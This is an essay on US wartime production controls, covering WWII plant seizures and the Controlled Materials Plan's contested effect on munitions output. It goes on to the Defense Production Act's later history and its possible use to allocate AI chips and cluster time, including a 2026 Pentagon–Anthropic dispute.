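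Most managers cooperated and kept running their plants on the government's behalf. One seizure order, published by The American Presidency Project, directed the Secretary of War to let managers keep their functions as far as possible. Managers who resisted could lose control. In 1941 the War Department pressed the directors of Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker, into replacing its management, though the old managers were back by April 1942. At S. A. Woods, the president and vice president held a controlling interest, so the Army could not rely on the owners to replace them and instead brought in a Texas maker of cotton machinery to run the plants.

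Seizures varied just as much in length. The Army held Air Associates for two months and S. A. Woods for three years. It held the bearing maker Cleveland Graphite Bronze for about nine weeks in 1944, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*.

#### Montgomery Ward

The most controversial case involved Montgomery Ward, a retailer with 78,000 employees that sold goods by mail and through 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract at the Chicago warehouse, and the workers went on strike on April 12, 1944. The company's lawyers argued that its main business had nothing to do with the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle disagreed, partly because the company had sought and received tens of thousands of priority ratings from the WPB. The company had called itself essential to get scarce goods, which weakened its argument.

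Roosevelt ordered the seizure on April 25, and two days later soldiers carried Avery out of his office. But the Commerce Department was only nominally in charge of the company, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), and Avery could still manage most of its affairs by telephone. The department returned the company on May 9, after the employees voted in a union election. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake.

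After another strike in December, the Army seized the company's operations in nine cities. This time officers took control of its records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. A district court ruled the seizure illegal, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in June 1945, reasoning that "production" in the Smith-Connally Act included handling and transporting goods. The government gave the company back on October 18, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. By then the Army had put most of the union's demands into effect, but Time's *Experiment Querulous* reported that Avery promptly canceled the rules on union membership and dues.

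Whether these seizures count as nationalization depends on the definition. Hanna's *History of Nationalization in the US* defines it as bringing previously privately controlled assets under public authority, which would include the seizures. They do not count if nationalization requires a transfer of ownership, because the government took possession without taking title. The DPC's new factories were not nationalized by either definition, since they had never had a private owner.

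### What allotments could do without public plant

The CMP worked regardless of who owned a factory. A private shipyard and a government-owned engine plant both needed allotments, and the WPB could limit the metal each received without owning either. But the WPB could not use allotments to persuade a company to build a plant that might be worthless after the war, or to settle a strike, since withholding metal from a struck factory would only have delayed its production further.

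The three metals in the plan show how much public investment mattered. Aluminum output grew about sixfold, largely because of government-owned plants, and by late 1943 there was a surplus. Steel output grew by about a third, but the copper supply hardly grew. It was about 1.8 million tons in 1944, close to what officials had expected for 1942. Copper therefore comes closest to showing what allocation did by itself, although keeping the supply steady still took premium payments and more imports.

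The timing also makes it hard to separate the effects of allocation from the effects of public investment. According to Henderson's quarterly figures, the RFC and its subsidiaries had authorized about 74 percent of their spending on war facilities by the end of 1942, before the CMP took effect. Construction took up metal and labor in 1942, then freed them for other uses as the plants opened. Shortages would probably have eased in 1943 and 1944 even under a worse allocation system.

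Public money could not replace allocation. The DPC could pay for a smelter, but its builders still had to get steel and machinery that other programs wanted. The WPB divided the available metal and also sponsored about $2.4 billion of the DPC's projects, more than any other agency except the War Department.

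## How much the plan contributed to war production

Many historians have treated the CMP as the turning point of American war production. In *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), the writer Eliot Janeway claimed that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." His evidence was the growth in annual output. At constant prices, American munitions production rose from $31.6 billion in 1942, before the plan, to $56.4 billion in 1943, the year it took effect.

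R. Elberton Smith's official history, *The Army and Economic Mobilization* (1959), likened the launch of the plan to D-Day. Alan Milward wrote in 1977 that the government's central decisions about priorities became effective only with the plan, and suggested that landing craft would otherwise have run short of steel. The plan did not start to operate until April 1943, so Robert Perez and Edward Willett cannot be right when they say, in a 1989 biography of Eberstadt, that it broke the major bottlenecks in little more than a month after November 2, 1942.

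The Budget Bureau's history is more measured. *Full Tide of War* describes Eberstadt's reforms as "epochal" and judges the whole system of controls an extraordinary success. But it calls the cuts to the military programs a major first step, without which the controls would have been futile. It also says that by February 1943 controlling materials was becoming less urgent than scheduling production.

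Evidence beyond Janeway's totals also supports the favorable case. In 1942, production lines had stopped for lack of metal while other plants held steel they could not use. The CMP allocated metal according to approved production schedules, and the War Production Board reported that the plan ran smoothly from late 1943. It is reasonable to infer that the plan helped, but harder to say how much, since metal shortages might have eased anyway.

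Some writers have been more skeptical or have judged the plan on other grounds. The economist Seymour Harris thought in 1945 that its supporters had oversold it. Paul Koistinen, a historian of American mobilization, thought it very important, but only as part of a larger system. Gropman also reports Koistinen's view that the plan strengthened the hold of the military and the largest corporations on the WPB. Kawamura (2026) argues that the PRP, the CMP and component scheduling helped shape American mass production after the war. The plan could have had these effects even if it added nothing to output in 1943.

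### Monthly output

The most detailed challenge to Janeway was *The Paradox of Planning* (1996, revised 2013), by John Landon-Lane and Hugh Rockoff. Rockoff had accepted the usual view of the plan in a 1984 book. He and Landon-Lane changed the test by using monthly and quarterly data.

Annual totals can mislead when output is rising quickly. Suppose a factory makes 5 engines in January 1942 and adds one to its output each month until June 1943, when it makes 22. After that it stays at 22 a month. The factory makes 126 engines in 1942 and 249 in 1943. Someone who saw only these totals might credit a plan that began in July 1943 with the increase, although monthly output never rose after June.

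The WPB's monthly index measured the physical output of weapons, valued at fixed prices, usually those of August 1943. When the CMP became compulsory in July 1943, the index had already reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum, so output rose by only about 16 percent between that month and the peak.

Simon Kuznets made separate estimates that allowed for the inexperience of the new war industries, which he thought were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries in early 1943. By his estimates, war output still grew by 68 percent from 1942 to 1943, but by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

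July may be too late a starting point, because some firms had begun using allotments in April. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore also tested for structural breaks (months when the trend of a series changes) without assuming a date. For each candidate month, they measured how much better the data fit if the average monthly increase changed at that point. They then checked whether the largest improvement was bigger than chance would produce.

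| Munitions series | Months when the trend changed | Average monthly change in the index, period by period (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | January 1942, December 1943 | 0.65, then 4.35, then −0.77 |
| Aircraft | January 1942, April 1944 | 0.59, then 4.96, then −4.44 |
| Ships | January 1942, November 1943 | 0.71, then 4.50, then −1.43 |
| Communication equipment | January 1942, January 1944 | 0.41, then 5.29, then −1.41 |
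| Guns | January 1942, January 1943, December 1943 | 0.59, then 6.17, then 2.00, then −2.54 |
| Ammunition | January 1942, February 1943, December 1943 | 0.93, then 2.45, then 2.84, then 2.49 |

Growth in total war production sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and stopped around the end of 1943. The tests found no change in the growth rate between those dates. For combat and motor vehicles, they found no change at any point, perhaps because the Army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines.

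Ammunition was the only series that sped up in 1943. The change was small, about 0.4 points a month. It came in February, two months before the CMP took partial effect, so the plan's allotments cannot have caused it. Ammunition output kept rising until January 1945, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute to the late start of heavy fighting in Europe and to Allied leaders' mistaken belief that Germany and Japan would give up sooner.

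The plan could have raised output even if the trend stayed steady, because growth normally slows as an economy runs out of idle workers and factories. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tried to allow for this with a regression that related the monthly percentage growth of munitions output to the number of unemployed workers in the previous month and to whether the CMP was in force. Their data for each series ran from January 1942 to the month it peaked, so that later cuts in orders would not count against the plan.

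As expected, output grew faster when unemployment was higher, because more people were available for work. The CMP coefficient for total munitions was 1.16, meaning that output grew 1.16 percentage points a month faster under the plan than unemployment alone would predict. The coefficient was positive for every category except aircraft, but never statistically significant.

The regression is weak evidence either way. Its published statistics imply a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the true effect could have been harmful, zero or large. An extra 1.16 points of growth a month would have added about 7 percent to output over six months, which would have mattered in a war, but too few months passed between the start of the plan and the peak to measure an effect of that size. The stronger evidence against Janeway is that most of the growth happened before the plan could have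 caused it.

### Overclaiming and unused allotments

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also used the WPB's accounts for the fourth quarter of 1943 to question whether the metals were still scarce enough for the plan to matter. Steel is in millions of short tons, and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Claimants' requests | Estimated supply | Allotted to claimants | Passed on to prime consumers |
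|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper-base alloys | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminum | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The study gives two figures for the carbon steel allotted to claimants, 16.898 million tons in the text and 16.699 million in its table. This comparison uses the table's figure, and the difference does not affect the argument.

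Claimants asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the WPB expected to have. Some of the excess came from programs that were too large, and some was padding by agencies that expected a cut. *Full Tide of War* says that supply officers had been overstating their needs since February 1942. They exaggerated how much steel a tank contained, how many spare parts an army would use and how fast it would fire its ammunition. They also set delivery dates too early. Some tried to complete equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. This used up steel, textiles and valves, which delayed equipment that the campaign in North Africa turned out to need.

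The WPB then allotted more carbon steel than it expected the mills to supply, partly because it knew that some allotments would go unused, which officials called "attrition." In the fourth quarter, claimants passed on 15.9 million of their 16.7 million tons to prime consumers. More allotments went unused further down the chain, but the study has no figures for those losses.

The WPB attributed attrition to several causes, including plants that lacked the workers or machines to use their metal and changes in the military program that made orders unnecessary. Smith's Army history adds that firms had overstated their needs, found other sources of metal or kept allotments as an emergency reserve. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that only the emergency reserves are consistent with a shortage. They reason that firms would not have left so many rights to metal unused if it had been very scarce.

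This argument is convincing for aluminum, because the WPB allotted less than the estimated supply and claimants passed on even less. But unused allotments do not show that every firm had enough metal. Allotments moved along chains of contracts, so a Navy contractor could have more steel than it needed while a farm machinery maker had too little. A successful rationing plan would also bring orders close to supply, so the balance between them cannot show that the plan was unnecessary.

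Carbon steel stayed scarce longer than the other metals. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, but steel did not peak until March 1944. The War Production Board (WPB) reported that carbon steel was still the main limit on programs in the first quarter of 1944, when steel plate was so short that the armed forces needed a special quota for it. In the second quarter the WPB could meet all military and essential export requests, and manpower and components had replaced metal as the limits on war production. Supplies tightened again in the third quarter, partly because the armed forces had drafted workers from metal production.

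The CMP was therefore most likely to have helped war production during its first year, from April 1943 to March 1944, mainly by allocating steel. This is a shorter period and a narrower task than Janeway's account implies, but steel was not yet abundant everywhere when the plan began.

### Shipyards and aircraft factories

A better division of metal could have improved efficiency without changing the trend in output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that the ratio of munitions to steel production peaked in December 1943 after a small spurt, but it had been rising before the CMP and had made similar jumps earlier. Munitions output also rose relative to copper and aluminum production about six months after the plan became compulsory. They attribute this rise to aircraft makers using up their stocks because they expected the government to cut orders.

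Shipbuilding allows a closer look at the plan's effect, because the Maritime Commission kept detailed records for every ship and used a great deal of carbon steel. Output per hour of labor in its yards rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and a temporary peak later that year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as an upper bound on what the plan could have added. Most of the gain probably came from building the same designs repeatedly. Workers in destroyer yards, for instance, used standard templates to cut parts.

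The 12 percent is an upper bound on the improvement, but the plan could have contributed more if it prevented worsening steel shortages from reducing productivity. The yards' stocks of steel are weak evidence for this. Relative to current use, stocks fell to their lowest level in August 1943, as one would expect if the CMP had stopped yards from hoarding. But the decline had begun after May, and stocks soon rose again to roughly their early wartime levels. In 1944 the yards turned to faster cargo ships and military vessels, and propulsion machinery and skilled labor became more important limits than steel.

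The WPB could not fully enforce the plan in aircraft production at first. An office in Dayton, Ohio, divided certain aluminum shapes among aircraft manufacturers. It apparently asked for more than it needed, and the WPB allotted it less than it had requested. The CMP's rules then required the office to reduce planned aircraft production to fit the allotment, but it didn't. David Novick, Melvin Anshen and William Truppner called this a "double set of books" in their 1949 history of the production controls.

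The two sets of figures agreed only after two quarters. Aluminum production had peaked three months before then, and aircraft production peaked two months after. The evidence for this double accounting is clearest for one category of aluminum, but later passages in the 1949 history suggest the practice was more general.

Output per worker in aircraft factories kept rising strongly for several quarters after July 1943, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff could not rule out some benefit from the plan. But the factories had other reasons to improve, since their inexperienced workers had learned their jobs and new plants specialized in single models. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate*, adds that new capacity had already solved the aluminum shortage by the time the CMP took effect. Soon the Army had enough planes, and pilots became the limiting factor.

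### The announcement and the November cutbacks

The CMP might have affected production before it allocated any metal. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because the WPB had already replaced one system after another. *Business Week* put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported the final plan's announcement. A manufacturer who expected strict rationing in eight months also had a reason to hoard steel in the meantime.

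Their answer deals better with manufacturers than with the government. From November 1942, the services had to collect bills of materials and convert their programs into tons of metal. This could have exposed impossible programs months before the first allotments. But any such effect would be hard to separate from the cuts the Joint Chiefs of Staff made on November 26, only three weeks after the WPB announced the plan.

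Those cuts, rather than the CMP, may have resolved the shortages. But the monthly figures don't show that either one raised output, because total munitions production grew at about the same rate before and after November 1942. If the cuts helped, they probably did so by stopping work on unnecessary plants and equipment or by slowing the growth of shortages.

The cutbacks and the CMP also depended on each other. Novick, Anshen and Truppner thought the plan's most important aim was to cut the arms program to a realistic size, which it did by stating every project's needs in the same few metals. A single round of cuts was not enough. In late 1943, a year after the Joint Chiefs had reduced the program, the claimants were again asking for far more steel than existed.

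Donald Nelson was less impressed by this use of the plan. He wrote after the war that by the time an agency asked for metal, it had already signed the contracts and its manufacturers were looking for supplies. He thought control had to come earlier, when officials decided what to buy. He had reason to defend his dismissal of Eberstadt, but the persistent overclaiming supports his view. The CMP could refuse metal to an excessive program, but it could not prevent officials from starting one.

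The plan may also have kept output from falling after its peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that a factory with trained workers and reliable suppliers should be able to keep producing as long as orders continue. But suppliers had not been reliable in 1942, and without the CMP the WPB would have needed some other way to keep metal arriving on time, at least until steel became easier to get in 1944. The output figures cannot show how well an improved PRP would have done this.

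### Profits and time to build

Most of the growth in war production may have had causes other than the CMP. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that weapons and factories took time to build, and that profitable contracts drew in firms and workers. They compare the war economy to the California gold rush of 1849, when the government also offered to buy a product on attractive terms and people hurried to supply it.

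Corporate profits after tax, at 1939 prices, rose from $6 billion in 1941 to $9 billion in 1942. The industrialist Henry Kaiser used the war to enter shipbuilding, steel, magnesium and aircraft. When DuPont began building a powder plant at Charlestown, Indiana, the town grew from 800 people to 15,000, far more than it could house. The Pacific Coast also gained 1.8 million people from other regions between April 1940 and November 1943.

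The delay caused by construction fits the timing well. The contracts for the Big Inch, a pipeline that carried Texas oil toward the East Coast, date from July 1942, and oil was flowing by February 1943. A large plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber was running in May 1943, eight months after a presidential committee settled the design of the rubber program. Many projects from the rush of contracts in early 1942 would therefore have started producing in late 1942 or 1943, with or without the CMP.

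Construction time also helps to explain the break in January 1942. Factories ordered after Pearl Harbor could not have been producing a few weeks later, so the first acceleration must have come from plants that the government and private firms had begun in 1940 and 1941, and from existing factories that switched to war work. Bossie and Mason cite an estimate that ordering machine tools in advance saved six months in producing a four-engine bomber, a much larger gain in time than anyone has shown for the CMP.

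The comparison with a gold rush works less well. A miner in 1849 might spend more than his gold was worth, while a munitions maker with a cost-plus contract took almost no risk, as Rockoff himself points out. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) shows that federal agencies also worked hard to limit excessive profits and recover them afterwards. Gropman reports that the fee on cost-plus contracts was usually about 5 percent of the cost, or 4 percent for the Army Air Forces. Contractors earned good total profits on a huge volume of safe business. This supports Bossie and Mason's view that the government drew in private firms mainly by taking over their risks.

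Profit also did not persuade every firm to switch to war work. Before Pearl Harbor, the car companies resisted partial conversion, arguing that it was more efficient to keep making cars and convert completely when they had to. The WPB then banned car production, and the last wartime car left the line on February 10, 1942. The industry had been using 80 percent of the country's rubber, about half of its malleable iron and 13 percent of its copper. It later made more than half of all American aircraft engines.

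This transfer of resources mattered because the total supply of materials was hardly growing. Moore found in *The Decline in the Rate of Growth of Industrial Materials Output* that production of industrial materials stopped rising in June 1941 and stayed roughly level for more than two years. Aluminum was an exception, but most of the extra munitions had to be made from materials previously put to other uses. Bans on civilian products and the early priority ratings helped to shift those materials well before the CMP. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore have a stronger case against crediting the CMP than against crediting government control in general.

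Profits can explain why so many firms wanted to make weapons, but not how thousands of manufacturers coordinated their work. Unlike miners in a gold rush, manufacturers usually depended on one another to deliver parts on time. The rush for contracts helped cause the shortages of 1942, and price ceilings kept the market from allocating metal, so someone still had to divide the steel among firms.

*Industrial Mobilization*, a chapter on the lessons of the war economy, argues that the size of American war output was no miracle, because the country had abundant raw materials, excellent transport, skilled workers and two oceans to protect it. With those advantages, the United States would probably have produced an enormous quantity of munitions under several different systems of control.

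### The mix of weapons

The CMP probably did more to improve the mix of production than to increase its volume. The output index does not measure the mix, because it counts a million dollars of unneeded tanks the same as a million dollars of urgently needed landing craft. If the plan moved steel from the tanks to the landing craft, the armed forces would have gained even if total output stayed the same. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at broad categories such as ships and guns, which are too coarse to show most such changes.

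Milward's claim about landing craft is therefore more defensible than Janeway's claim about firepower. Once military leaders wanted more landing craft, allotments could reserve the steel for them. But the plan did not determine how many to build. Roosevelt had to raise their priority in 1942, when the Navy was concentrating on destroyers and other vessels to fight submarines. According to an Econlib article on Alexander Field's *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, the Navy had expected to capture working ports soon after each invasion. The resulting shortage of landing craft delayed or prevented several campaigns.

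Field finds a similar problem in synthetic rubber. Officials first planned to make most of the main ingredient from petroleum, although factories had more experience making it from alcohol and the country had a large surplus of grain to make alcohol from. Only 80,000 of the planned 550,000 tons were to come from alcohol, and even that alcohol was to be made from petroleum. Field argues that this choice slowed production and used equipment that the aviation fuel program also needed. Even if the WPB had allocated steel perfectly among the rubber plants, it would still have been supporting the slower process.

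The CMP had more influence over choices within an agency's program. Milward complained that the Navy insisted on aluminum for ships' furniture when aircraft makers needed the metal. Under the CMP, the Navy had to take aluminum for furniture out of its own allotment, which gave it a reason to use something else. But any aluminum it saved would go to other Navy projects unless the WPB reduced the Navy's allotment and gave the difference to the aircraft program.

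The best test of the plan would compare what each program was supposed to deliver with what it did deliver, before and after the CMP. Landon-Lane and Rockoff did not run that test. In November 1942, Stacy May of the WPB compared monthly schedules with deliveries and found that the gap was widening. If the gap narrowed most under the CMP for products that used a lot of steel, the plan would deserve more credit than the output totals suggest.

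## The Defense Production Act from the Korean War to AI

Most of the legal powers behind the CMP lapsed after 1945, but Congress restored them within five years. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman asked for authority over production, and on September 8 he signed the Defense Production Act (DPA). *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The DPA originally had seven titles.

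| Title | Power in 1950 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | Still in force |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans and purchases to expand production | Still in force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed by 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, surveys, enforcement and other provisions | Mostly still in force |

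Title I kept the wartime distinction between priorities and allocation, and reused some of the wording of 1942.

### The second Controlled Materials Plan

Charles Wilson, who had taken over the CMP from Eberstadt in 1943, returned to government in December 1950 to direct the mobilization. The National Production Authority, a new agency in the Commerce Department, handled industry. It began with priority ratings, but used a single grade, DO, for all defense orders. This kept buyers from competing for higher grades as they had in 1942, but it did not limit how many orders could carry the rating.

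On July 1, 1951, the agency started a second Controlled Materials Plan, again for steel, copper and aluminum. At first the plan covered military programs and the industries supporting them, while makers of cars, refrigerators and other consumer goods bought what remained. In October officials extended it to civilian goods.

The Korean War took about a seventh of American output at its peak, compared with more than a third in the Second World War. Most of the metal therefore went to civilian users, and officials had to divide it among firms that had little to do with the war. AI chips also go mainly to commercial buyers. In that respect, the 1951 plan is a closer precedent for allocating them than the 1943 plan.

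The second plan ended in June 1953, a few weeks before the armistice. The system that replaced it still reserved metal for defense contracts but no longer rationed the civilian market.

### DO and DX ratings

Since 1984 the Commerce Department has run what remains of these controls as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. It has two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which programs get DX ratings, which helps keep them scarce.

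Contractors must pass the rating down to their suppliers, as they did in 1942. But when two equally rated orders conflict, the supplier now fills the one due first, and goes by which arrived first only if both are due on the same date. The supplier has to rearrange its other work only if it could not otherwise deliver a rated order on time.

*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) reports that the Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. Most of these orders probably don't delay other buyers, because defense buyers purchase a small share of what most industries make. That may also be why priority inflation has not returned. It could return for AI chips if rated orders approached the total supply.

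The government has used its allocation power far less often. The regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a firm reserve capacity for rated orders that it has not yet received.
- A directive tells a firm to take a particular action or refrain from it.
- An allotment sets the most that a firm may use of a material, service or facility for a stated purpose.

The CMP's basic instrument therefore still exists in the regulations, although officials have not run a comparable plan since 1953.

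One of the few recent uses of allocation came during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reserved certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves for domestic use. Exporters needed the agency's approval, and customs officers could hold a shipment while FEMA decided whether to keep the goods in the country. The rule limited exports but gave hospitals no quotas, whereas the CMP would have divided up the supply.

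Officials relied more on priorities. Baker counts 18 times in the second half of 2020 that the Trump administration used them to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration later used them to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker thinks the government did not use the act to its full effect in 2020, and prefers the later approach of working out needs with the companies first.

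### The steel seizure case

While the second CMP was in force, a wage dispute threatened to stop the steel mills. The companies refused to raise wages unless they could raise prices by more than the government wanted to allow. Wilson resigned over the dispute in March 1952. On April 8, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills. The managers stayed on to run them for the government, as managers had in most wartime seizures.

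The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Title II of the DPA allowed requisition, but Truman had not followed its procedures, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome for the emergency. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. After the ruling, the owners got their mills back and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

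Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

A president who seized an AI developer today would have less statutory support than Truman had, because Title II lapsed the year after his seizure. Congress formally repealed it in 2009, according to the U.S. Code (2022). A narrower law from 1948 still lets the president take possession of a company's plant, for fair compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. That law was written for factories, and it would be a stretch to apply it to a company whose main product is access to a model.

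In 1952 the Court counted Congress's refusal to grant a seizure power against Truman, and Congress's decision to let Title II lapse looks like a similar choice. Defenders of a seizure could still argue that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding its use, which would put the president in Jackson's uncertain middle group. The ruling does not threaten the Title I powers, since Congress granted them by statute. The law therefore makes it much easier for a president to control what an AI company buys and sells than to seize the company.

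### Chips, cluster time and the text of Title I

Title I applies to "materials, services, and facilities." AI chips almost certainly count as materials, because the act's definition includes components, products and other articles as well as raw materials.

It is less clear whether the act covers cluster time, meaning the use of a stated number of networked AI chips for a stated period. The act defines services to include any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology. Data centers are buildings, and the act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services relating to their use. The definition of materials also includes services ancillary to using them. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government could use Title I to get priority access to cloud computing, at least in a crisis.

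The case is strongest for cloud companies, which sell cluster time every day. A developer training its own model on its own machines could argue that it is not providing a service. The regulations let a firm reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the previous two years. A private cluster might qualify for this exception. The Commerce Department could change the rule, since the act lets the president require anyone capable of filling an order to accept it. The department could also use the allocation power, which does not depend on anyone placing an order.

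#### Controlling the civilian market

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

A president could fairly easily argue that advanced AI chips are critical, but the second finding would be harder to support. If the armed forces needed only a small share of the chips, they could get them with rated orders and leave everyone else's purchases alone. The case would be stronger if defense work needed so many chips that giving it priority would leave hospitals or power companies without any. Allocation could then spread the shortage more fairly.

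The purpose of the plan would also matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has broadened the act's definition of national defense over the years. The definition now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Allotting chips to defend power grids from hackers would probably fit, but allotting them to universities, or to slow down a leading developer, would be harder to justify.

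The Act's requirement for findings oddly mentions only "material," not services or facilities, so the government could claim that it needs no findings to control the market for cluster time. A court might well resist that reading, because Congress apparently wanted to protect ordinary buyers and the definition of material already covers some services.

Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. The government's best answer would be that Congress passed Title I so that officials could control the supply of basic materials, and that within about a year they were rationing metal to civilian manufacturers. That history makes it hard to call economy-wide allocation an unexpected use of the law. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by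 Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act carefully.

The Act has a separate provision for energy, which requires three findings. The government used it to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000–2001. Baker imagines using it to route power to data centers, which might let officials influence a developer's computing capacity without controlling its chips directly.

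The government could not copy the wartime price controls, however, because the DPA does not permit wage or price controls unless Congress authorizes them separately. An AI company could receive the right to buy 10,000 chips and still have to pay whatever price the shortage produced.

### Compensation and liability

The DPA kept the wartime protection for companies that break a contract to obey the government, and that protection can cover informal pressure as well as formal orders. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, when military work was taking priority. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $25 million for the airline and held that the manufacturer could rely on the act even where officials had only asked for priority.

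The customer usually cannot recover its loss from the government either. In 1918 the government requisitioned a mill's entire output of steel plate, including plate that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A start-up that lost its place in the queue for chips would probably face the same problem.

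Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when the government takes possession of their property. The government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine during a labor dispute in 1943, and the Supreme Court later held that the seizure, though temporary, was a taking that required compensation. A data center's owner would likewise have a strong claim if officials took it over, but a much weaker one if they only limited how many chips the owner could buy. The outcome would be harder to predict for orders between these cases, such as one reserving half of a private cluster for government work.

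The act also does not require the government to reimburse a company that is sued for harm done by a product it was ordered to supply. Chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders and later paid to settle claims by veterans. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse two of these companies. It treated the act's protection as a defense against liability, not as insurance. An AI developer compelled to supply a model for a dangerous use would therefore have reason to ask for an indemnity in its contract.

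### The AI reporting order of 2023

The government's first major use of the DPA on AI developers was to collect information. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, directed companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power.

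The Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the act, which lets the government survey industries and subpoena records. Baker had recommended using this power for AI two years earlier, noting that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had published no assessment of the American AI industry since 1994. The cluster reports would have given officials some of the information that the WPB got from manufacturers' inventory reports.

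Critics thought that Congress had meant section 705 for studies of industrial capacity, and that recurring reports on safety tests amounted to regulation. Supporters could point to the section's broad language and to the military importance of AI. When President George H. W. Bush renewed the act in 1992, he had already warned that the section's survey power could intrude inappropriately on business owners and workers in peacetime.

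The courts never settled the matter. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic disputed the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February, officials reportedly threatened to invoke the DPA to make the company comply. Instead, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded its models. The threat implied that the military needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with the label's implication that Claude endangered it.

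Two courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled for the company in August and called the label unlawful retaliation. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court does not review decisions from California, so it did not overturn the earlier ruling. Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that its decision exposes firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

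These cases concern the label, so they do not settle whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The government could argue that Anthropic already sells the model and can plainly fill the order. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may reject a rated order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and that Anthropic's terms include its limits on use. If the Pentagon wanted a version trained without certain refusals, Anthropic could add that it has never supplied such a product.

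Anthropic seems to have the better argument on retraining, because the priority power mainly determines whose order a firm fills first. The argument over contract terms is closer. The government could avoid both disputes by claiming some of the company's cluster time, but that would give it computing power without the model.

### An act that keeps expiring

Congress must renew most of the DPA periodically, and it has recently done so for only a few months at a time. The act lapsed in October 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a law passed in November extended it to January 30, 2026, and another passed in December extended it to September 30. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, under a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New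 Defense Production Starts* reports that the House cleared the measure on September 1 and it became law the next day.

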